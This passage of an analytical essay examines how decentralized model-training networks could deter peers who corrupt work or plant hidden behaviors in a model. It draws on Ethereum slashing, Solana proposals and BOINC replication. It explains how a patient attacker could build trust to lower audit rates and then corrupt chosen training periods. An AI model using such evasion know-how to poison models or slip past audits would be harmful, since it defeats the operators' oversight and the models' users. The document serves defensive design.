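Organizers could measure c by secretly corrupting some of the work in a test run and counting how often the usual checks expose it. They would need to include subtle corruptions and planted behaviors, because checks that catch a peer sending zeros may still miss both. They could also save the records of real runs and later recompute randomly chosen periods. If the checks caught most of the test attacks and the recomputation found nothing, undetected sabotage would be a much less likely explanation.

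To distinguish deterrence from lack of interest, organizers would have to vary the penalty. They could randomly assign different deposits and audit rates to a series of test runs, announce these terms in advance, and compare the number of confirmed attacks. More attacks on the runs with weaker penalties would be evidence of deterrence. If there were almost no attacks even where an attacker had nothing to lose, lack of interest would be the more likely explanation. Penalties should be the same for every stage within a run, because an attacker could otherwise move to the stage with the smallest deposit.

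Test runs would still attract few people who stand to gain much from outside the network, since nobody will rely on the resulting models. So operators would also need to publish records from models that people use, including how many checks they made, how many peers failed, what caused each failure and how often they restored an earlier checkpoint. If attacks increased as a model gained users, that would suggest earlier runs had been safe mainly because attackers had little to gain.

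## Penalties in proof-of-stake chains and volunteer computing

Networks that pay strangers to train models are only a few years old, so there is little record of slashing on them. Ethereum has been able to confiscate stakes for longer, since December 2020, and volunteer computing projects, in which people donate computing time to science, have dealt with cheats since about 1999.

### Two signatures that prove a fault

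Ethereum's validators do a different job from Bittensor's. They propose blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks to accept, signing each block they propose and each vote. Each must stake at least 32 ETH, the network's currency. According to eth2book.info's *Slashing*, a validator is slashed only for signing contradictory messages, such as two different blocks at the same height or two conflicting votes.

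If a validator signs two different blocks for the same height, anyone can check the two signatures almost instantly, without knowing which block was right. One honest observer is enough to report the fault, and according to eth2book.info, volunteers have been doing so quickly. Looking for contradictions also takes much less computation than rerunning work, so the verifier's dilemma is less of a problem.

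A signature on an activation proves much less. If the peer at stage two signs and sends 2.03 when the correct number is 2.00, the signature proves only that the peer sent 2.03. Proving the number wrong requires a recomputation like Verde's, because a statistical check can show only that the number is unusual.

In the design by Lu and colleagues, stage two sends the same output to stages three and four. If peers had to sign each output with its batch number, a peer who sent two different versions would leave signed proof of the contradiction, which others could check without recomputing anything. But a peer planting a behavior can send the same output to both stages. An honest peer might even fail this test if it restarted after a crash, repeated a batch on another card and signed a slightly different result.

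### A fine that grows when many validators fail

Ethereum's rules, set out in Ethereum's *Electra*, first take 1/4096 of a slashed validator's stake, or about 0.008 ETH out of 32. A second penalty follows about 18 days later:

penalty = min(B, 3 × S × B / T).

B is the validator's stake, S is the total stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after, and T is the total stake on the network. If the slashed validators hold 1 percent of the total, each loses 3 percent of its stake. If they hold a third, each loses its entire stake. A group needs about a third of the total stake to make honest participants accept conflicting records, so a group that can do this risks losing all of its stake.

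A validator that fails alone loses less than 0.1 ETH in total, or only about 0.3 percent of its stake. Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* puts the second penalty at 0.00009 ETH. The validator also loses ETH for the votes it misses during the roughly 36 days before it can withdraw. eth2book.info estimated this loss at up to 0.083 ETH when the network had 500,000 validators.

The first penalty rose from 0.25 ETH to 1 ETH before falling to its current, much lower level, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (Neuder and Monnot, 2023) proposed changing it because Ethereum planned to let one validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate of 1/32, a single mistake would have cost such a validator 64 ETH.

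This formula would suit a training network badly, because one dishonest stage peer may be enough to plant a behavior, whereas one dishonest validator can do little to Ethereum. Suppose 330 peers each stake $10,000 and the network catches one of them planting a behavior. The second penalty would be 3/330 of the stake, or $91. An attacker caught with eight accounts would lose about $5,800 of $80,000.

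The formula could also penalize honest peers. If a faulty software update made a third of them fail the same recomputation, they would all lose their whole stakes. Ethereum's validators have a reason to run different programs because shared software exposes them to a similar risk, but peers in a training network that relies on exact recomputation have to run the same program.

### What the slashed validators had done

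Rated's *Slashings* counted 573 slashed validators by June 5, 2026, of which 227 belonged to people staking on their own. The slashings took place on 151 days. Helius' *Bringing Slashing to Solana* reported that the 484 validators slashed by May 2025 were less than 0.05 percent of all validators.

Nearly all slashings with an established cause resulted from mistakes. According to eth2book.info, all but one appear to have happened because an operator ran the same validator on two computers at once, perhaps to keep a backup ready, and the two copies signed conflicting messages.

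Two of the larger incidents fit this pattern. In February 2021, 75 validators run by the company Staked lost about 18 ETH in total after what The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021) described as a technical issue. In September 2025, the network slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr, another staking company. They normally ran through SSV, a system that lets several operators run a validator together. SSV reported that Ankr had mistakenly started a second copy outside the system during maintenance. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also blamed operator error for that day's slashings and found no fault in the software.

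Published explanations of slashing events are not always reliable. Helius attributes the slashing of 100 Bitcoin Suisse validators in November 2023 to inactivity, but Ethereum does not slash validators for being inactive.

The one known exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes finished blocks to validators and keeps the contents hidden until the validator has signed. In April 2023, a validator tricked a relay into revealing a block early, then published a different block that took money from the traders in the first one. US prosecutors put the proceeds at about $25 million. The fine at the time was 1 ETH, worth less than $2,000, and the entire 32 ETH stake was worth less than $60,000. The fault was fully provable, but the validator stood to lose far less than it gained from the attack. This single case is the closest in Ethereum's record to the attacker who treats a stake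 as an expense.

Cosmos, a family of proof-of-stake chains, offers milder evidence that people treat fines as prices. Its chains usually slash 5 percent of a validator's stake for signing two blocks at the same height, and 0.01 percent for staying offline for a long time. Helius counts 111 slashings for double-signing across 57 of these chains, and 12,143 for being offline. Some validators who want to shut down just stop their computers and pay the smaller fine, which is $1 on a $10,000 stake.

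### Solana's years without automatic slashing

Solana, another large proof-of-stake chain, has operated since March 2020 without automatic slashing. Its participants could agree to restart the network and remove a culprit's stake, but Helius reported in 2025 that they had never done so.

Protos' *Solana kept quiet about Alpenglow upgrade breakages* (2026) notes that Solana has halted several times. Helius traces an outage in September 2022 to a validator whose main and backup computers both became active and produced conflicting blocks. The same mistake accounts for most slashings on Ethereum, where operators kept making it despite the threat of a fine, though such a threat might have made the Solana operator more careful. Solana's developers have since fixed the fault that let duplicate blocks stop the network, and its software now shuts down if it detects a second copy of itself.

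Plans for slashing separate the evidence from the penalty. St. John (2024), in *SIMD-0204*, describes a program that checks and permanently records proof that a validator signed two versions of a block, but takes no stake. A second proposal, SIMD-0212, would add the penalties. Under the version Helius describes, conflicting votes would cost nothing if the validators involved held less than about 1 percent of the total stake. Above that, each would lose a fraction

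(3 × (x − 0.01))²,

where x is their share of the total. At 10 percent, the loss is 7.3 percent of their stake, and above a third it is everything. A lone attacker among 330 equally staked training peers has a share of 0.3 percent and would lose nothing.

Everstake's *Is Slashing Coming to Solana?* (2026) reported in July that slashing was still not active and that the penalties were under discussion. One unsettled problem is that a validator could lose its whole stake but keep its full voting power until the end of the current period. No further fine could deter it during that time. A training network that slashes a stage peer should therefore remove it from the pipeline at the same moment.

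Solana replaced its original voting protocol on October 21, 2026, as The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) reports. Validators now pay 0.8 SOL for each period in which they take part, according to EconoTimes' *Solana (SOL) Validators Face 0.8 SOL Charge Each Epoch Under Alpenglow* (2026). Honest and dishonest validators pay the same amount, so the charge may keep some people out but gives those who join no reason to act honestly.

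Comparing Ethereum with Solana doesn't show how much slashing deters attacks. Known attacks by validators are rare on Ethereum, which has slashing, and Solana ran for years without it. Slashing may have deterred some attacks on Ethereum, but validators on both chains have other reasons to be honest. They hold tokens that would lose value after an attack, and many are companies with customers and a public reputation. An anonymous owner of a gaming card may have no such tokens, customers or reputation to lose.

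### Cheating for points in SETI@home

SETI@home, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 1999, used volunteers' computers to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. Each computer analyzed small pieces of the recordings, and volunteers received credit for completed work. The credit had no cash value, but the project published rankings of individuals and teams.

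Some volunteers cheated anyway, altering the program or returning results for work they had not done, to move up the rankings. Others modified the program just to make it faster, which could also produce wrong results. Because some people cheated for rank, the gain g in the deterrence inequality can include status as well as money, and a network that stops paying for a task may still attract people who want to be seen doing it.

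The main defense was to send the same job to more than one computer and compare the results. BOINC, the general platform that grew out of SETI@home, made this replication available to other projects. It accepts two results if they agree, and otherwise sends the job to more computers until enough results match. Projects can allow for small rounding differences or send copies of a job only to similar machines.

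Replication also limited inflated claims for credit. Early versions of BOINC let each computer report how much work it had done. If two computers returned matching results but one claimed 30 points and the other 20, both received 20. A cheat needed control of both computers to gain from an inflated claim.

This carries over only partly to training. A SETI@home job was a separate file that could go to any computer, and a false result usually spoiled only that job. Scientists could also recheck any promising signal. A stage peer's job depends on parameters that keep changing, and other peers start training on its output before a second computer could check it.

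### When trust makes an attack easier

Running every job twice halves the number of different jobs a project can complete. BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication, which checks a computer's results less often once it has built up a good record. BOINC counts how many results in a row from each computer have matched another computer's. It replicates all of a computer's jobs until the count reaches a threshold, after which the chance of replication falls toward zero as the count rises. A wrong result resets the count to zero.

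Suppose BOINC replicates every job until a computer has ten confirmed results in a row, then checks each job with probability 1/N, where N is the number of confirmed results. The audit probability q is 10 percent at N = 10 and 1 percent at N = 100. Only checked jobs add to N, so reaching 100 takes about 4,900 honest jobs on average. This is a strong defense against people who want quick points, because they would have to do thousands of jobs properly before they could fake many.

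A patient attacker may be willing to do this honest work. In a paid training network, someone planning to plant a behavior in the model would earn the normal reward for the work, then attack when checks were rarest. If the stake is $10,000 and checks always detect a corruption, an attacker who needs only one period would lose $100 on average at q = 1 percent, compared with $500 at the earlier rate of one check in 20.

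Earned trust also helps a slow attacker. In the earlier 1,000-period example, checking one period in 20 caught 39 percent of attackers, but at N = 100 the network would catch fewer than 10 percent. Each check that missed the corruption would also count as a confirmed result and make the next check less likely.

A training network could set a minimum audit rate that no reputation can lower, and check everyone more often near the end of a run, when there is less time to train out any damage. Both measures give up some of the savings. BOINC can check trusted computers less because it aims for a low average error rate over a huge number of jobs. One wrong result in 100,000 may barely affect the science, but someone planting a behavior in a model might need to cheat in only a few well-chosen periods.

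No campaign to plant a behavior in a model is known from either proof-of-stake chains or volunteer computing projects. Ethereum's validators order transactions and SETI@home's volunteers searched for radio signals, so neither group had a model to corrupt. SETI@home's rankings also offered little to anyone seeking a large gain outside the project, so its record is not evidence that replication stops such attackers.
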